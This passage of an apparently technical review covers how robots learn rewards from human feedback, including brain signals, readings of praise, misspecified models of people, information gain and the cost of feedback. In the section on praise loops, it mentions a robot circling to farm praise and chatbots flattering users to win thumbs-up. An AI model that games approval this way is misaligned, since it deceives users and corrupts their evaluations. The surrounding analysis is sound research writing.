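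These figures apply to people whose data the classifiers had trained on. For new people, the two-level scores averaged about 0.49, no better than guessing. Adding a fifth of the new person's data to the training set raised them to only about 0.55. Even the higher scores may be too optimistic, because the researchers cut the signal into overlapping windows. If neighbouring windows were split between the training and test data, some of the test signal was also in the training data. The researchers also didn't train a robot or game character with the signal, so its value as a reward is untested.

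Santaniello and colleagues suggest adding skin conductance and muscle activity in future work. Skin conductance rises with both excitement and alarm, so a robot would need other evidence to tell which it had caused.

### What the person has to do

Giving feedback through brain signals doesn't require pressing buttons, but it still takes effort. Akinola and colleagues' participants spent 5 minutes learning the task, 20 calibrating the decoder, 5 testing it and 25 giving feedback, while wearing 64 electrodes. Iturrate and colleagues used only 16 electrodes but asked people to blink and move their eyes only during rest periods, which would be very hard to do while walking around a kitchen.

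Calibration also requires moves that the engineer knows to be right or wrong. This is easy in a grid world, but in a task where only the owner can tell, the engineer has to calibrate on a simpler task and hope that the decoder still works on the real one. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an experiment with eight people that avoided this step. For each possible target on a 25-position grid, the software worked out which of the cursor's moves would have been mistakes, then favoured the target that best fitted the brain responses. It reached more correct targets than a system with ordinary calibration (6.9 against 4.0 on average) but also more wrong ones (1.5 against 0.1). The method also needs a short list of possible goals.

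Another limit is that participants may lose interest. Santaniello and colleagues' participants called watching the two games "boring", and Akinola and colleagues suspect that a lack of engagement may explain their two failures. Zhuang and colleagues excluded 12 of their 32 drivers because of motion sickness or too little engagement.

For most people, pressing a button is much easier than wearing a cap of electrodes. The case for brain signals is stronger for people who can't press a button. Iturrate and colleagues designed their method for users of prosthetic limbs. All their participants were able-bodied, but they cite earlier work that decoded error responses in patients with severe motor disabilities.

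## What happens when feedback is misread?

A button press is easy to detect, but a robot can still misinterpret it. Suppose the rug robot is learning the way to the goal, and after each move its owner presses a green button for praise (+1) or a red one for blame (−1). The robot receives only the number, so the engineer must decide in advance what the number means.

### Four readings of praise

The simplest option is to treat praise as a reward like any other and have the robot collect as much of it as possible. If f is the feedback for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state, a standard update rule is

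$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \big[f + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here Q estimates all the praise still to come, α is the step size and γ discounts later praise.

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, assumes that the owner has already considered where a move leads. A press then judges the move's long-run worth, and adding future praise would count the future twice. The robot only learns to predict the feedback for each move,

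$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha \big[f - H(s,a)\big]$$

and picks the move with the highest prediction.

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013, treats a press as a label that marks the move as right or wrong. Suppose the owner labels moves correctly with probability C, and the robot starts with even odds. After Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the move is right is

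$$P(a \text{ is right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C at 0.8, one label gives 80% and two give 94%.

COACH, a method that MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced, treats praise as a comment on improvement. The feedback estimates how much better the move was than the robot's current habits, a quantity called the advantage:

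$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Q^π is the total reward the robot would get by making this move and then following its current policy π. V^π is the total it would get by following π from the start. The robot changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Praise makes a move more likely and blame makes it less likely. Under hypothesis B, crossing the rug carries a penalty of 5, so crossing is worth −1, while standing still is worth 0 and going around is worth 2. If the robot nearly always crosses, standing still is 1 better than usual and should get praise. Once the robot nearly always goes around, standing still is 2 worse than usual and should get blame. Praise for going around should fade from 3 to 0 as going around becomes a habit.

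The survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* points out that feedback evaluates the move the robot made without naming the best one. Under all four readings, then, the robot still has to find a better move by trial and error after blame.

### How a robot can live off praise

Suppose the clean route runs along two sides of the rug. The owner praises every step along the route toward the goal, blames a step onto the rug and praises a step off it. The robot is now one step from the goal, where the run ends, so finishing earns 1. It could also step onto the rug (−1), step off at an earlier point on the route (+1) and take two steps back to where it was (+1 and +1). Each lap earns 2. With γ at 0.9, circling forever is worth

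$$\frac{-1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3}{1 - 0.9^4} \approx 4.18$$

A robot that treats praise as reward to be added up will keep circling over the rug and never finish. The owner could stop this only by making blame more than twice as strong as praise. Under the other three readings of the feedback, the robot finishes because it considers only which of its possible next moves has earned praise. Similarly, chatbots that flatter users to get a thumbs-up are collecting approval that users meant as an evaluation of the answer.

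### Do people mean praise as a reward?

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested what people intend by their feedback, using loops in which a learner can collect rewards by going in circles. Someone who means praise as an incentive should avoid creating such loops. In the first experiment, 39 people watched virtual dogs make single moves in a yard of nine tiles, where a path led past a garden to a house. They responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

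Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback with at least one loop that would bring a reward-seeking dog a net gain. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, gave an average reward of 1.20. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper on the same experiment, identified only one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising learner.

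But only about 15 people used praise to label the right move. Another 16 praised nearly any step onto the path, even away from the house, and criticized steps into the garden. With this second group's feedback, TAMER and policy shaping would rate walking back as highly as walking forward, and COACH would reinforce both. The dog would learn to stay out of the garden but might never reach the house.

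In two more experiments, people trained a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve. After two days of perfect behaviour, the six-step loop still earned 0.67 on average. After seven days, it earned 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Participants had gradually reduced their praise for correct moves, though not to zero. Ho and colleagues take this as further evidence that people use feedback to communicate, since a teacher using incentives could have removed the loop much sooner. The evidence is fairly strong for simulated dogs, but the treats were free and the dogs had no preferences of their own.

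People also seem to interpret punishment as communication when others use it. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) report that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

### The same move, praised or blamed

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback also depends on what the learner did before. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, tolerably or well. In the third, it took the tolerable route. The table shows the feedback participants gave on the first step of the third round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

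| Earlier behaviour | What the tolerable route meant | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked over the green tiles | an improvement | 9.8 | 24 |
| Tolerable: avoided them by a long route | no change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest allowed route | a decline | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step if they had seen worse before it, and to blame the same step if they hadn't. This contradicts the assumption in TAMER and policy shaping that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current policy. It doesn't fit COACH's formula exactly either, because a dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but people clearly blamed it, and they didn't blame the declining dog any more strongly.

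When a trainer's praise fades over time, a robot that misreads the change can unlearn correct behavior. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. The robot stays still, and its owner gives a single +1 for this correct choice. With a learning rate α of 0.5, the prediction for staying still falls to 2.5, so the robot moves forward next time. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real wheeled robot, which drove off after being rewarded for staying. COACH avoids the problem because any praise strengthens the action it follows.

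The robot also learned five behaviours with COACH, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three that didn't require combining simpler behaviours. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the kinds of feedback COACH was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft.

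Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can also learn suboptimal behaviour, whether people's feedback represents reward, the right action or improvement. They proved that a modified version converges for all three kinds of feedback.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

Demonstrations can be communication too. Suppose the routes across and around the rug are equally long. An owner who doesn't care about the rug and only wants to reach the goal is equally likely to take either route, while one who cares always goes around. If the owner goes around, a robot that assumes this behaviour raises its belief that the rug matters from 50% to 67%.

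If the rug is harmless, an owner who knows that the robot is watching might cross it on purpose to show that it's fine. A robot that expects this will treat the owner's walking around the rug as proof that the rug matters.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a similar example with grass and pavement. They call people literal if they just do the task and pedagogic if they choose demonstrations to inform. In their basic model, a teacher picks demonstration d with a probability proportional to the belief that d would give a literal robot in the true reward function:

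$$P_{\text{teach}}(d \mid R) \propto P_{\text{literal}}(R \mid d)$$

If the robot expects teaching from an owner who is just walking to the goal, it will wrongly become certain that a harmless rug matters whenever the owner happens to go around it. If it reads a teaching owner literally, it will only be too cautious, staying 67% sure when it could have been certain.

Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this. Let U be the shared payoff, such as the accuracy of what the robot infers, with the person listed first and the robot second. Then

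$$U(\text{teach}, \text{teach}) \ge U(\text{teach}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{lit}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{lit}, \text{teach})$$

The outer two inequalities hold because a robot that responds optimally to one kind of person does at least as well with that person as any other robot. The middle one rests on the assumption that teaching a literal robot works at least as well as ignoring it. A literal robot's worst result is therefore at least as good as a teaching-aware robot's. This argument covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that the literal reading is better when most people teach.

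Evidence from real people favours the literal reading more strongly. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from 60 participants in a grid with tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or worth minus two points. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration, and tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles. The literal robot was more accurate with both groups, although its lead with the teaching group wasn't statistically significant.

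Part of the explanation is that many people in the teaching group didn't behave like the model of a teacher. That model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90%, but it was still more accurate than the literal robot. People must therefore also have differed from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

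A model that predicts people's behaviour better won't necessarily infer their reward functions better. Milli and Dragan give a small example where one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but assigns the true reward functions a probability of 0.125, compared with the other's 0.148. (The paper's formula for the second figure has an extra factor of 2/3, apparently a slip.) Prediction depends on how probable each act is, while inference depends on how much that probability differs between reward functions.

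### When the robot is wrong about the options

A robot can also misjudge which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and higher prices.

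The researchers classify these errors by how the assumed choice set differs from the real one and by whether the best option in either set was available to the person. They simulated 24 cases of each class in grid worlds with lava. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the real choice set, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Class | Robot's assumed set | Best option available to the person? | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
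|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | too small | yes | too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | too large | yes | too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | partly overlapping | yes | too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | too large | no | too low | 0.23 |
| B3 | partly overlapping | no | no clear pattern | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most of these errors didn't change what the robot did. A1 and A2 cancel out exactly, because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and both directions of error are equally likely. Individual errors can still be harmful, and the second condition fails if an engineer always overestimates what people can do.

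The errors are worse when the best option wasn't available. Suppose a chair blocks the way around the rug, so the owner reluctantly demonstrates the only remaining route, which crosses the rug. A robot that doesn't know about the chair treats this as a choice to cross rather than go around. With β at 1, its belief in B falls from 50% to 5%, although the demonstration gave no evidence about the rug.

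In B3, the robot also fails to consider the bad options that the person rejected. If the owner crossed the rug once to avoid crossing it twice, that choice is evidence that crossing is bad. But if the robot considers only the single crossing and the blocked route around the rug, the owner chose the worse of the two, so the robot wrongly infers that crossing is good. In one B3 case, the regret reached 24.7.

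Most of these choice sets were random, but Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic bias. Their simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. This small difference caused a regret of 0.67.

### When the robot overrates the person

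Even with the right choice set, the robot can overestimate how carefully the person chose. Suppose the owner compares the two paths and prefers the one around the rug. If the owner's β is 0.2 but the robot assumes it is 1, the robot's belief in B rises to 0.889 when it should rise only to 0.617. If the owner prefers crossing instead, the belief falls to 0.05 when it should fall only to 0.37. In this example, the robot would still reach the right hypothesis after many answers, so the main danger is that it acts on the first few.

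*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* explains why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If the person makes a mistake that loses a reward of δ, the likelihood of that choice under the true reward function R* is at most

$$P(c \mid R^*) \le \exp(-\hat\beta \, \delta)$$

where β̂ is the assumed β. For a mistake that loses 3, the limit is 0.55 with β̂ at 0.2, 0.05 with β̂ at 1 and 0.0000003 with β̂ at 5. One slip can therefore practically eliminate the truth. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β̂ is, and a low value only makes the robot less confident.

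The paper also tests estimating β from data. In a calibration phase, people receive a known reward function and give feedback as if it were their own. The engineer then picks the β that makes their feedback most probable. In simulations with very noisy feedback, the estimated β worked much better than setting β to 1 and nearly as well as the true value. It also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moments, even though β isn't meant to describe such biases.

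In a study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study is small, but it supports using a separate β for each kind of feedback.

### When the robot lacks the feature that matters

The robot may also misread a correction because its features don't include the reason for the correction. Suppose a robot arm carries a mug past a sleeping cat, and someone pushes the arm away from the cat. The robot's features include height above the table but not distance from the cat. If the push also lowers the path, the robot changes the weight on height. From then on, it carries mugs lower, and it may still pass just as close to the cat.

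Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a way to detect this in a 2020 paper on misspecified hypothesis spaces. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. Suppose the owner pushed with 10 newtons of force when 2 would have lowered the mug just as much. Judged by height alone, the owner wasted most of the effort, so the β that best explains the push is low. The robot then learns little from the push instead of confidently changing the wrong weight.

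A low β can also mean that the owner is clumsy. Pushes in random directions would suggest clumsiness, while repeated corrections near the cat would suggest a missing feature. This test fails if the missing feature is correlated with a known one. If the cat always sleeps beside the laptop, pushing the mug away from the cat looks like an efficient way to protect the laptop, and the robot will be confident in that wrong explanation until the cat sleeps somewhere else.

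### What the remedies cost

Engineers can design a learner to work with several meanings of praise, as the modified version of COACH does. But a proof that such a learner converges doesn't limit how many times the robot's owner has to press the feedback button, and it doesn't cover people who praise every step. Engineers could instead explain to people how the robot interprets praise, but this takes training time and requires people to change their habits.

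A robot that interprets demonstrations literally misses some of what good teachers convey. In the rug example, the robot stays at 67% and needs more demonstrations. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, and think simpler robots may be better for this reason.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward larger choice sets because this makes the disastrous B3 errors less likely. A larger set also adds options to the calculation, and it doesn't help with the blocked route around the rug. In 2021, Jonnavittula and Losey instead recommended that robots underestimate what people could have done. Asking the owner "Could you have gone around?" would resolve the uncertainty in this case, but it would interrupt them.

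Choosing a low β is easy for the engineer, but it makes a careful owner answer more questions. If the true value is 1 and the robot assumes 0.2, it needs four or five answers to become as confident as it should be after one. Calibrating β took 20 responses for each type of feedback in the simulations. It also requires people to give feedback based on a reward function that isn't their own, and they may be more careful in such an exercise than at home.

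A missing feature requires the most work from the owner. After the robot detects the problem, the owner has to teach the robot the feature, for example with feature traces.

Fitting β also can't correct every kind of bias. When simulated people were too optimistic about what would happen, the fitted value did no better than the default. With extreme optimism or pessimism, all the sampled reward functions explained the behaviour about equally badly, so changing β couldn't identify the true one.

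## How much does each kind of feedback tell, and at what human cost?

Most remedies for misread feedback require more feedback, and people have limited time to give it. To choose among a demonstration, a rating and a comparison, an engineer needs to know how much the robot would learn from each and how much work the person would have to do.

### Measuring what the robot learns

Expected information gain is the average reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the reward function. If c is the feedback and R is the reward function, it equals

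$$IG = H(c) - \mathbb{E}_R\big[H(c \mid R)\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(c) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will do. Because people make mistakes, the robot would still be uncertain even if it knew the reward function. It subtracts that remaining uncertainty from H(c) to get the information gain. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this measure to avoid questions that people can't answer. For example, if a robot asks its owner to compare a path with itself, the robot can't predict the answer at all, but the information gain is zero.

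Suppose the rug robot assigns equal probability to A, in which the rug is harmless, and B, in which crossing it lowers the reward by 5, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the owner compares the two paths, the robot gains 0.50 bits when they prefer going around and 0.71 bits when they prefer crossing, or 0.60 on average. If the owner instead watches the robot set out across the rug, a stop gives 0.93 bits, but the owner would stop only about 14% of such runs. A run without a stop gives 0.02 bits, so a watched run gives 0.14 bits on average.

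The ranking changes if the robot also considers C, in which the goal is worthless. The table shows the expected information gain in bits with β at 1. The rating is bad, okay or good, with known cutpoints at 0 and 3. The demonstrator had the option of standing still.

| What the robot considers possible | Comparison | Rating of the crossing | Demonstration | Watched run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
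| A, B or C | 0.55 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 0.69 |

With C included, a watched run is more informative than a comparison, because an owner who doesn't care about the goal would stop nearly every run. The information gained also depends on which behaviour the person judges. Rating the path around the rug would not help distinguish A from B, since that path is worth 2 under both.

Another measure is the volume of reward functions that the feedback leaves possible. It assumes that people never make mistakes, so their feedback gives inequalities that the reward must satisfy. If the reward has two weights, the possible pairs of weights form a disk, and one inequality cuts it in half. A second cut at right angles to the first leaves a quarter of the disk, while a cut almost parallel to the first removes almost nothing. A stop counts as one inequality, however many uneventful runs the person watched before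 it.

An engineer can divide either measure by the human time the feedback takes, but has to decide which time to count. Suppose a comparison takes 7 seconds and a run takes 30 seconds to watch. When A and B are the only options, the comparison gives about 18 times as much information per second as the watched run. If the owner is in the room anyway and only pressing the switch counts as work, at one second per press, the watched run gives about 12 times as much per second as the comparison.

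### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining volume for four types of feedback in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They used a small grid with two kinds of tiles and drew 100 random sets of feedback for each type and number of queries. With five queries, demonstrations left the smallest volume, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops.

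A single demonstration left only a thin wedge of the disk, and further ones changed little. Comparisons started with a wide wedge but came close to demonstrations after 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off much earlier and still left large wedges after 20. In this model, a correction compares two trajectories with the same starting point, and a stop compares a run only with its own continuation, so further corrections and stops tend to repeat earlier cuts.

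With unlimited feedback of one type, comparisons leave the smallest volume of possible reward functions, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones or two with different starting points, whereas demonstrations show only that the best trajectory is better than the others.

Larian and colleagues state this as three propositions. Let H_type be the set of reward functions consistent with all possible feedback of one type, and G its volume. For demonstrations, corrections and stops alike,

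$$H_{\text{comparison}} \subsetneq H_{\text{type}} \quad \text{and} \quad G(H_{\text{comparison}}) < G(H_{\text{type}})$$

The proof is short. Every inequality that follows from a demonstration, correction or stop would also follow from some comparison, so the full set of comparisons rules out at least as much. The propositions assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the person never makes a mistake. (The printed definitions for corrections and stops omit the condition that the preferred trajectory must really be better, but the proofs need it.)

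The propositions are weaker than they seem. To show that comparisons are strictly better, the paper assumes that at least one comparison rules out reward functions that the other type of feedback leaves possible, which is nearly the conclusion itself. The advantage also comes partly from questions that people may struggle to answer, such as whether a poor trip from the door is better than a poor trip from the window. The paper describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations when the budget grows, but demonstrations are ahead in its own measurements at every budget up to 20.

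Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2020, with an algorithm that chose its own queries. They tested it in grid worlds of 25 by 25 tiles, where the reward depended on each tile's red, green and blue values. One version could request only demonstrations, another only comparisons, and a third whichever of the two was expected to rule out more reward functions. They ran each version for ten rounds with each of 50 true reward functions and measured regret in four new grid worlds. Demonstrations removed a lot of uncertainty at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually removed more. The version that could use both started with demonstrations and switched to comparisons, ending with lower regret than demonstrations alone and needing fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

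The selection rule somewhat favoured demonstrations, because it scored a comparison by its less informative answer and a demonstration by its average result. It also counted each as one query. The switch from demonstrations to comparisons still makes sense, because once the robot has a rough estimate of what the person wants, more demonstrations mostly confirm it, while a comparison can target the remaining uncertainty.

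Bıyık and colleagues prove that if people are Boltzmann-rational, a robot that collects demonstrations first and then chooses its comparisons learns at least as much as one that does the reverse. The robot can use demonstrations to decide which comparisons to ask about, but it has no such control over the demonstrations people give. The theorem doesn't establish how many of each to collect, which depends on how much effort they take.

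### Why one room isn't enough

No amount of feedback from a room without a rug can distinguish A from B. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment allows trajectories to differ in ways that the first doesn't, some wrong reward function will fit all the feedback from the first and fail in the second.

Their teaching algorithm, HSCOT, therefore chooses the environments as well as the feedback. It first lists every inequality that any feedback in any training environment could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. It then picks pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

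The researchers tested HSCOT in two sets of 50 grid worlds, one of them with lava, and kept ten of each set for testing. The baseline used the same number of randomly chosen pieces of feedback. In the test worlds without lava, HSCOT's regret was zero with every type of feedback, while random teaching always left some. In those with lava, HSCOT's regret was close to zero. Across all 50 lava worlds, however, teaching by stops left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three types left none. HSCOT also needed the most environments to teach with stops, averaging 8.9 over both sets, compared with 6.9 for comparisons, 6.9 for corrections and 4.9 for demonstrations. More environments would mean more human work if they were real rooms, because someone would have to arrange each one.

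Stops left less regret than comparisons in one case, when the feedback was random and the worlds contained lava. The stops usually came just before the robot entered the lava, which carried by far the largest penalty. Two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so comparing them usually gave little information about it. Feedback that gives little information on average can therefore still be the best evidence about a rare danger.

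HSCOT's teacher knows the true reward function and never makes a mistake, so the results show how efficiently an ideal expert could teach, not how well a robot could choose its own questions or how well its owner would answer them.

### Six types in ten environments

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested neural reward models on harder tasks. The ten environments were six simulated walking, running or swimming robots, a robot arm that sweeps an object into a hole, and three driving tasks. Software generated 10,000 pieces of each type of feedback from the true reward function or from well-trained policies:

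- **Ratings** sorted segments of up to 50 steps into ten levels by their true total reward.
- **Comparisons** picked the segment with the higher total, leaving out pairs that were nearly equal.
- **Demonstrations** came from the best available policy, and the reward model learned to prefer them to random behaviour.
- **Corrections** paired a segment with a better one that an expert policy had produced from the same starting point.
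- **Descriptions** gave a value to a group of similar states and actions.
- **Descriptive preferences** compared two such groups.

The researchers then trained new policies on each learned reward. In three environments, some types of feedback led to policies as good as the experts. In others, including those with the swimming robot and the four-legged robot, all the policies did much worse than policies trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually did best, although demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Other types of feedback often matched or beat comparisons.

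The success of descriptions is weak evidence that they would work as well when people provide them. The software created them by sorting up to 500,000 steps into 10,000 groups and giving the reward model the average true reward of each group, which is close to giving it the correct answer. A person would have to assign a value to thousands of combinations of joint angles and movements, and the researchers acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect.

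They also added noise, which reduced accuracy most for ratings and comparisons and less for descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained policy, especially with corrections, perhaps because it made the reward model rely less on tiny differences. The noise took a different form for each type of feedback. For example, it shifted the scores in ratings but altered the recorded states and actions in demonstrations, so it's hard to say whether equal noise settings represent equally careless people. Rankings of feedback types also depend on the β that people have for each type.

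The most important finding may be that accurate reward functions didn't reliably produce good behaviour. In the simulated humanoid, policies came close to expert performance even when the learned reward correlated poorly with the true one. In the four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the policies were poor. This is partly because many errors in a reward function don't affect what a robot does. In the rug example, the robot should go around whether the penalty for crossing is 5 or 50, so learning which it is adds information without changing the robot's behaviour in that room. A reward function can also be accurate on the recorded behaviour but wrong about what a new policy tries. Measuring feedback in bits or volume therefore can't replace testing the final behaviour.

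### What feedback costs in time and money

All these experiments used simulated people, so a demonstration took no more effort than a click. Real people have to watch, think and sometimes move a robot. The table lists times from studies of human feedback. Some of these times are calculated from reported totals.

| Task | Time per answer | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two short clips | 3–5 seconds | Christiano and colleagues |
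| Compare two clips of a simulated robot | 7 seconds | White and colleagues |
| Rate one such clip good or bad | 4 seconds | White and colleagues |
| Compare two examples of driving | 18 seconds | Zhuang and colleagues |
| Compare two images overall | 53 seconds | Collins and colleagues |
| Compare two images on eight qualities | 186 seconds | Collins and colleagues |
| Compare long written answers | 6 minutes | Wu and colleagues |
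| Mark the errors in a long written answer | 6 minutes | Wu and colleagues |

The time a judgment takes seems to depend more on the material being judged than on the type of feedback. Comparisons take anywhere from a few seconds to six minutes, while the times for rating and comparing the same clips differ by less than a factor of two. An engineer therefore can't use timings from a study of robot clips to budget for checking written answers against sources.

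Wage costs differ just as much. At an assumed $15 an hour, 10,000 comparisons would cost about $210 at 5 seconds each and $15,000 at 6 minutes each. At 30 seconds each, the typical length in Pani and colleagues' robot experiments, 10,000 demonstrations would cost about $1,250, excluding the robot and the time to reset it. Bansal and colleagues' costs don't reflect human wages because GPT-3.5 made the labels.

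### Physical effort and mistakes

Merker and colleagues compared the workload of answering preference questions with that of physically guiding a robot arm. Participants rated how demanding each task was using a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower means less demanding.

| | Preference questions | Guiding the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
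| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

The difference in physical demand is large and statistically significant. The overall workload difference isn't, and it mostly disappears when physical demand is left out. Each group had only 12 people, so the overall workload for preference questions could plausibly be anywhere from slightly higher to much lower. The groups also came from separate studies. One group guided a real robot arm to correct earlier demonstrations, while the other watched simulated trajectories on a screen. The comparison supports the claim that clicking is physically easier than moving a robot arm, but it doesn't show that choosing between trajectories takes less thought.

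When people make mistakes, they need to give more feedback to convey the same information. In the rug example with A and B, a comparison gives 0.60 bits if the owner always follows the formula. If the owner answers one question in ten at random and follows the formula for the rest, it gives 0.46 bits, almost a quarter less.

Very noisy signals lose much more information. If a robot makes equally many good and bad moves and a brain-signal decoder classifies 65% of them correctly, each judgement gives 0.07 bits, compared with 0.71 for a button press that is right 95% of the time. Akinola and colleagues' participants took about 3.3 seconds per brain-signal judgement, counting preparation. These judgements are about as fast as the quickest comparisons in the table, but they provide information slowly because each one gives so little.

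### Choosing what to ask for

A robot that can estimate the information and cost of each type of feedback can choose which type to ask for. Callaghan's thesis *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (2023) notes that most earlier work gave people only one or two ways to teach. In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022) let the robot choose between several types, such as demonstrations, corrections and preferences, by estimating the information gain of each on a common scale. They describe their algorithm as the first to do this. Jeon and colleagues' earlier experiment had used the remaining volume instead of information gain. Engineers can also set a cost for each type. For someone who can't move a heavy arm, they could set the cost of demonstrations so high that the robot almost always asks for a preference.

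Setting these costs takes some judgement, because bits of information and human effort have no common unit. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes a baseline that weighs what the robot would gain from a preference or a demonstration against the cost of asking. To make this comparison, the baseline has to multiply the costs by a scale factor. The smaller the factor, the more often the robot interrupts its owner instead of guessing.

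The effort of answering also determines when the robot should stop asking. If the rug robot's owner keeps preferring the path around the rug, the expected gain from each new comparison falls from 0.60 bits to 0.28 and then to 0.05. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a method that stops when another question is no longer worth the effort. If a comparison needs an expected gain of at least 0.1 bits to justify that effort, the robot should stop after the second answer.

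The most informative question may still be a poor one to ask, because people may find it arbitrary and misleading, as Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey point out in *Here's What I've Learned* (2022). Suppose a robot is already sure that its owner wants a clean rug, and asks them to choose between two paths that both cross the rug in order to learn about speed. The owner could reasonably conclude that the robot has learned nothing about the rug and spend ten minutes teaching it again.

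## How can different kinds of feedback be combined?

A robot may have a comparison, a stop and a demonstration from the same owner, but it needs a single reward function to act on. The simplest way to combine the evidence is to multiply the likelihoods. If D_m is all the feedback of type m, then

$$P(R \mid D_1, \dots, D_M) \propto P(R) \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(D_m \mid R)$$

In the rug example, the owner's preference for going around is 8 times as likely under B, in which crossing lowers the reward by 5, as under A, in which the rug is harmless. A stop on the way to the rug is 109 times as likely under B. Together they favour B by about 870 to 1, so a robot that started with even odds now gives B a probability of 99.9%. The likelihoods determine how much weight a stop gets relative to a comparison, so no engineer has to choose it.

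Combining types of feedback helps most when each is ambiguous in a different way. Suppose the robot also considers C, in which the goal is worthless too. The stop leaves it 79% sure of C, and the comparison barely changes that. If the owner then demonstrates the path around the rug, the robot becomes 99% sure of B.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves in general that two sources of feedback leave less ambiguity about the reward together than either does alone, if each resolves something the other can't. The paper adds that most sources seem to share similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same, so collecting feedback in a second environment may help more than adding a second type of feedback.

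### When evidence counts twice

Multiplication assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is known. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the owner has just washed the rug. On such a day, they stop any crossing and prefer the path around, even if they normally don't care about the rug. Allowing for this, the stop is only about 5.8 times as likely under B as under A, and so is the comparison. Multiplying the two gives 34 to 1. But a wet rug would explain both at once, so the correct ratio is

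$$\frac{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.953 \times 0.269}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.119 \times 0.0025} \approx 5.8$$

After the stop, the comparison adds almost nothing. A comparison on another day would be worth much more.

The same problem can arise within one type of feedback. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticizes earlier methods for treating successive pushes on a robot arm as independent, when a person's next push often depends on the previous ones. Its method evaluates the whole sequence together.

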